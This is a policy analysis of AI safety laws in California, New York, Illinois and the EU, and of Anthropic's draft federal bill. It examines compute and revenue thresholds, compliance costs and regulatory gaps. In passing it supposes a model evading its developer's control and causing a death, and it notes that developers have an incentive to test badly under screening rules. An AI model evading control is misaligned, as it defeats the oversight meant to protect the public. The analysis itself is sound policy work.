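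This argument will weaken as computation gets cheaper. If the price falls by 30% a year, the same run will cost about $38 million in three years and $19 million in five. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was that around 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

So far, growth seems to have been slower. There were three known models in May 2026, far fewer than even Epoch AI's conservative projection of about ten by 2027. The count may be too low, because companies can keep their figures secret. But Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, so some leading developers may also have needed less compute than expected.

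Even if cheaper computation lets many start-ups cross the threshold by 2030, the expensive state duties would apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that passes that mark would take on all the duties at once. But at the earlier illustrative figure of $3 million a year, they would cost about 0.6% of its revenue, so it is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid them.

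Investors might still worry about future duties. A start-up that raises money for a run of this size hopes to become a large company or be bought by one, and in either case the full duties would apply. Legislators could also lower the revenue threshold or add to small developers' duties. These concerns are reasonable, but it's hard to find evidence that they have stopped anyone from investing or training a model. The trade groups' joint letter against SB 53, as reprinted by the legislature's committee, gives no example of a start-up that lost an investor or cancelled a training run because of the bill.

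Legal uncertainty is a more practical problem. A start-up planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations can't be sure which experiments and synthetic data count toward the total, because the state laws have no detailed counting rules. It may need a lawyer to find out whether it has any duties. But if it assumes that it does, it will mainly have to write a short report that it could have put in its model card.

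The complaint is much stronger in Europe. At the same chip price, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $11 million, and a company that pays for one takes on every duty of a systemic-risk provider. The Future Society estimates compliance costs at €981,000, roughly a tenth of the cost of the run. If computation became 30% cheaper each year and compliance costs stayed the same, they would exceed a quarter of the cost of the run within three years.

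The Commission could reduce this burden by readily exempting models far from the frontier, or by raising the threshold as training gets cheaper. If it does neither, the start-ups' complaint will be justified.

### Rich laboratories with little revenue

The revenue line can also excuse a laboratory that has plenty of money. Suppose a laboratory with no sales raises $2 billion from investors and spends $340 million on a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Money from investors isn't revenue, so all three states treat the laboratory as a small frontier developer. They don't require it to have a safety framework or to tell anyone how it protects the model's weights.

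If the laboratory uses the model only in-house, it doesn't have to publish even the basic report. This is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then.

The EU's duties don't depend on revenue, but they apply only to providers that place a model on the European market, so a laboratory that doesn't plan to do that could avoid them too.

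A big investor in a developer isn't necessarily its affiliate. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares an owner who controls both. A technology company with $100 billion in revenue could own 30% of a laboratory and supply all its chips without being an affiliate, provided it didn't control the laboratory.

New York's original test would have covered the laboratory in the example, which spent more than three times the $100 million threshold on compute. SB 1047 also used a spending test, covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Spending is a better measure than revenue of what such a laboratory can afford. But it is harder for outsiders to check, and a company that owns its chips can value their use in different ways.

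A rich company can also avoid the state duties by staying below 10^26 operations. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but by the estimate above, Qwen3-235B used less than a twentieth of that much compute. Whether this is a problem depends on how dangerous models below the threshold are. The investor-funded laboratory is a clearer failure of the revenue test, because it has crossed the compute threshold and can afford the duties.

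An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to send the legislature a proposal promptly after finding that less well-resourced developers could create substantial catastrophic risk. The final law relies instead on yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which begin in January 2027. New York's oversight office must start publishing its own annual report, with any changes it recommends, a year later. Both agencies will need to know which small laboratories have crossed 10^26 operations to judge how much the gap matters, but neither state requires those laboratories to disclose it.

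## Does the burden follow the risk, and would other tiers fit better?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a model below 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, so most of the duties don't apply to it, however capable it is.

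The figure already includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The state laws count that training too, so counting it can't push these models over the threshold.

### Which duties a smaller Claude model escapes

Anthropic hasn't said which models it means. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates training compute from public information, made a guess:

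| Claude models | Nesov's guess | State duties for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Probably below 10^26 | None |
| Opus 5.0 | Possibly below | None, if it is below |
| Opus 5.5 | Probably above | Full set |
| Mythos and Fable | Above | Full set |

If Nesov is right, Anthropic could sell Opus 4.8 in California without a transparency report. It could also leave the model out of its summaries of risks from internal use and, unless its own framework promises to include it, out of its risk assessments. If Fable evaded Anthropic's control and somebody died as a result, SB 53 would give Anthropic 15 days to tell the state, but it would not require a report if Opus 4.8 did the same. Anthropic publishes long safety documents voluntarily, but these laws wouldn't prevent it from stopping for the smaller models.

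Some duties remain because they apply to the company rather than to a particular model. "Most" implies that at least one model went over 10^26, which makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. It must therefore register and pay fees in New York and Illinois, follow California's whistleblower rules, and hire an auditor in Illinois from 2028. But the auditor would have little to check about Opus 4.8, because the company has almost no duties in Illinois for that model.

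Suppose a rival with the same revenue sells a model identical to Opus 4.8 and has never trained a bigger one. The rival would have no duties under the three laws. In the EU, both companies would have the full set of duties for that model if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

Better training methods widen the gap between burden and risk. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods developed since then achieve about three times as much with each operation. A developer could then build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. The state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the new model could be exempt from the duties that applied to the old one, though it would be just as dangerous.

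A small amount of extra training in reasoning can also make a model much more capable. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on it and given such training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1-high scored 77%, though the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. Similar training would bring a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations to a total of at most 8.8 × 10^25, so its developer would still have no duties under the state laws.

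The burden can also exceed the risk. A company that trains inefficiently can use 3 × 10^26 operations on a mediocre model and still have to produce a full set of documents for it.

### Anthropic's case for a lower threshold

On the day of the disclosure, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers.

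McCandlish thinks this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. Anthropic deserves credit for asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models, but the rule would cost it little. The extra tests and documents might cost about a million dollars per model, and the EU already requires most of that work for models Anthropic sells there.

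McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That explanation is incomplete, because even without that threshold, SB 53 would not have required a report unless someone had died or been injured.

### One operation or one dollar too many

Under the state laws, duties jump at two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue has no frontier-developer duties if it has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but one operation above that brings all of them. A frontier developer with revenue of exactly $500 million has only the basic duties, and one more dollar of revenue brings the rest, at an illustrative compliance cost of $3 million a year.

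Estimates of training compute are rough, so a developer near the threshold may not know whether a model has crossed it. The easiest way to be sure it hasn't is to stop well short of the threshold, and a run 20% smaller may produce a model nearly as good.

A developer that has already crossed the threshold can also keep its next model below it. It will remain a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, but it will owe no transparency report on a model it keeps at 8 × 10^25.

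The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose sales pass $500 million in June has until January to prepare, while one whose sales pass that level on 30 December has two days.

A second tier would make the step smaller. Suppose a state kept the full duties for revenue above $500 million but required companies with $100 million to $500 million to write a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments, at a cost of $1 million a year. Ignoring the small cost of the basic duties, the steps would look like this:

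| Revenue | Extra cost now | Extra cost with a second tier |
|---|---|---|
| Just above $100 million | None | $1 million, or 1% of revenue |
| Just above $500 million | $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue | $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue |

The jump in burden at $500 million shrinks by a third, but the new jump at $100 million is harder for a company of that size to bear. The state could instead excuse companies with $500 million to $1 billion from some duties. That would reduce the jump at $500 million without adding costs for smaller firms, but the relief would go to companies that can easily afford the duties.

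Each extra tier also makes the law harder to apply. The states now have one compute threshold and one revenue threshold. Two of each would create three compute bands and three revenue bands, or nine combinations. A developer would have to place each model in a band and check its revenue every year. A company with models in different bands would need different documents for each band. If only one state added a tier, companies would lose much of the benefit of having three nearly identical laws.

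### Four developers under five designs

Four hypothetical developers illustrate what each design would do. A model is "dangerous" here if it could give expert help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The model shown for each developer is the largest it has trained.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly spending on AI research | Dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
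| Large and inefficient | $20 billion | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | No |
| Large and efficient | $20 billion | 5 × 10^25 | $5 billion | Yes |
| Small with a large run | $20 million | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | Yes |
| Small fine-tuner | $10 million | 10^23, added to another company's 3 × 10^25 | $2 million | No |

If duties followed risk alone, the efficient giant and the small laboratory with the large run would have the heavy ones, and the other two would have few or none. The designs come out as follows:

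| Design | Large and inefficient | Large and efficient | Small with a large run | Small fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, at 10^26 | Full | None | Full | None |
| Compute and revenue, as in the states now | Full | None | Basic | None |
| 10^25 for large developers, 10^26 for others | Full | Full | Basic | None |
| Compute as a first screen, at 10^25 | Tests | Full | Full | None |
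| Research spending above $100 million | Full | Full | Full | None |

**Compute alone** was the test in SB 53 in early July 2025, before legislators added a revenue test. It covers a small laboratory that trains above the threshold, but not a large company whose efficient training keeps it below. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover both, along with many small firms whose models are far from the frontier.

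The current state laws, which set tiers by compute and revenue, are the worst of the options at matching duties to risk. The large developer with a harmless model has the full duties, while neither developer with a dangerous model does. The laws spare low-revenue companies the expense, even those with plenty of money from investors.

**A lower threshold for large developers.** Anthropic's proposal would close the most obvious gap by covering large developers that train capable models with less compute than the current threshold. It would not address small laboratories, which would keep their basic duties only if the states also kept the 10^26 threshold for everyone else. Big companies with mediocre models would have some unnecessary work, but they have the resources to do it.

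*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute as a first screen to pick out models for notification and testing, then use the results to help decide which safeguards are appropriate. In the example, only this design imposes the heavy duties on both dangerous models and not on the other two. The fine-tuner is exempt only if the law has something like the EU's one-third rule, because its model's total compute is above 10^25.

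A developer whose harmless model passed the screen would still have to pay for the tests. In The Future Society's estimate for a model at 10^25 FLOP, internal and external tests make up €621,000 of the €981,000 total, or almost two-thirds. The developer might, however, avoid expensive security and safeguards.

The screen also gives developers a reason to test badly, because finding a dangerous ability would bring heavy duties, so outside evaluators would have to do some of the testing. California is only starting to build a system for this. SB 813, signed in 2026, creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

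Someone also has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would give this job to a new state commission, which would consider how far AI systems can replace human mental work, how long they can operate by themselves, and how much compute was used to train them. This test covers much more than weapons and cyberattacks, so a model's skill at accounting might count towards the threshold.

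**Research spending.** Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The ballot measure also regulates companies, and would cover those that do substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain thresholds of scale, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

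A rule for the whole company covers the small laboratory, because research costs money even when a company has no sales. It can also cover risks that don't come from any one training run. If AI agents do most of a company's research, the danger may come from how fast the company is moving, and McCandlish says regulation should consider that speed as well as what models can do.

The design can also cover companies it shouldn't. Unless the law covered only general-purpose models, a bank that spends $100 million on AI for detecting fraud, including $5 million on one model, might have to produce a plan for preventing biological attacks. Companies could reclassify spending to stay under the limit.

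An advantage of a dollar limit is that small companies could use more compute before they were covered as computation became cheaper, without anyone amending the rule. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. If computation becomes 30% cheaper each year, the same money will buy about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in three years. But the compute allowance would grow even if training methods had improved and the same compute produced more dangerous models.

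The first screen would be the best of the five if tests were reliable. Because they are not, it would be safer for some duties to apply whatever the results. One is incident reporting, which takes little effort and matters most when the tests were wrong. Another is protecting the model's weights, which is needed before the tests are finished.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic had already written its lower threshold into a draft federal bill, which Politico obtained and published in October 2026. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

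Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as payment did not affect their independence. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to block the model.

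The government could block only models capable of causing at least $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if the harm came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Many developers whose models cross the 10^25 threshold might therefore have to pay for evaluations, even though the government could block very few of those models.

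David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

Sacks has a point if we consider compute alone. If prices fell 30% a year for three years, the cost of a run of 10^25 operations would drop from about $11 million to less than $4 million. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. That is too many for all of them to be at the frontier.

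But the objection depends on whether the threshold applies to every developer. McCandlish described the June proposal as a threshold for large developers, and Anthropic says the draft represents the proposals it has made since June. With a revenue test like California's, a start-up could cross 10^25 and have no additional duties until its sales passed $500 million. Without such a test, the bill would repeat the EU's main problem. Sacks also asks in his post whether 10^25 is still the frontier. Anthropic's disclosure seven weeks later suggests that some frontier models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, but so do much weaker ones, such as Mistral's Large 2 from 2024.

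Safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, makes several objections:

- The bill would override some state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard in return.
- The government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone.
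- An evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.
- The harm thresholds are too high, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a public statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino said that any override of state law should be narrow, and that Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. Cimino defended a role for the courts because the power to halt a model could be abused, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Cimino also said that the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

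In the reply, Cimino said that the court procedure would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. That seems to conflict with TechSpot's report that under the draft, no other US department, agency or office could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Congress would have to clarify this, since the government used export controls in June to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

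Sacks and Mowshowitz mostly object to different parts of the bill. Congress could both limit it to large developers, which would answer Sacks, and make it easier to block a dangerous model, which would answer Mowshowitz. Overriding state law is harder to compromise on. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a rival proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would set a federal floor.

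### Keeping the thresholds up to date

Two trends push a compute threshold in opposite directions. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so more small companies will cross a fixed threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Training methods also keep improving, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model, which is Anthropic's reason for lowering the threshold.

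A compute threshold alone can't both spare small companies and keep up with risk. With a separate revenue or spending test, legislators can lower the compute threshold without burdening start-ups. The states already have a revenue test, so they could do this more easily than the EU, where a lower threshold would impose the full duties on even smaller companies.

California's process is slow. The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations are due by January 2027, and it had not published any by early December. The legislature would then have to pass a bill. As Moses points out, California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A threshold recommended in January 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028. If training became three times as efficient in that year, a model that needed 10^26 operations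 at the start would need only 3.3 × 10^25 when the new threshold took effect.

Earlier bills would have allowed quicker changes. Under SB 1047, a state body would have set the main compute threshold starting in 2027, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust its definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns.

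Another part of California's government has already proposed much larger changes. On 18 November 2026, the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, published recommendations that Governor Newsom had ordered in September. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

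The governor's announcement gives no compute or revenue threshold. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include the small fine-tuner in the example, which would have to pay for independent tests of a model that poses little risk. The announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the agency may intend the heavier duties for fewer companies. Legislators will have to decide, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with them on the recommendations in January, Hashim and colleagues report.

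New York's oversight office, DIGIT, can add reporting requirements by regulation, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute, so presumably only the legislature can change it. DIGIT might still be able to reduce the gap by asking large frontier developers to list their capable models below the threshold and the compute used for each. That would take a company like Anthropic very little time and would show the state how much its law misses. The list wouldn't reveal a developer that had never crossed the threshold.

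The European Commission has the most flexible powers. It can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate individual models below the threshold, so it could impose duties on an unusually efficient model without covering hundreds of ordinary ones. Providers have less certainty than under a fixed threshold, because the Commission could designate a model after its release.
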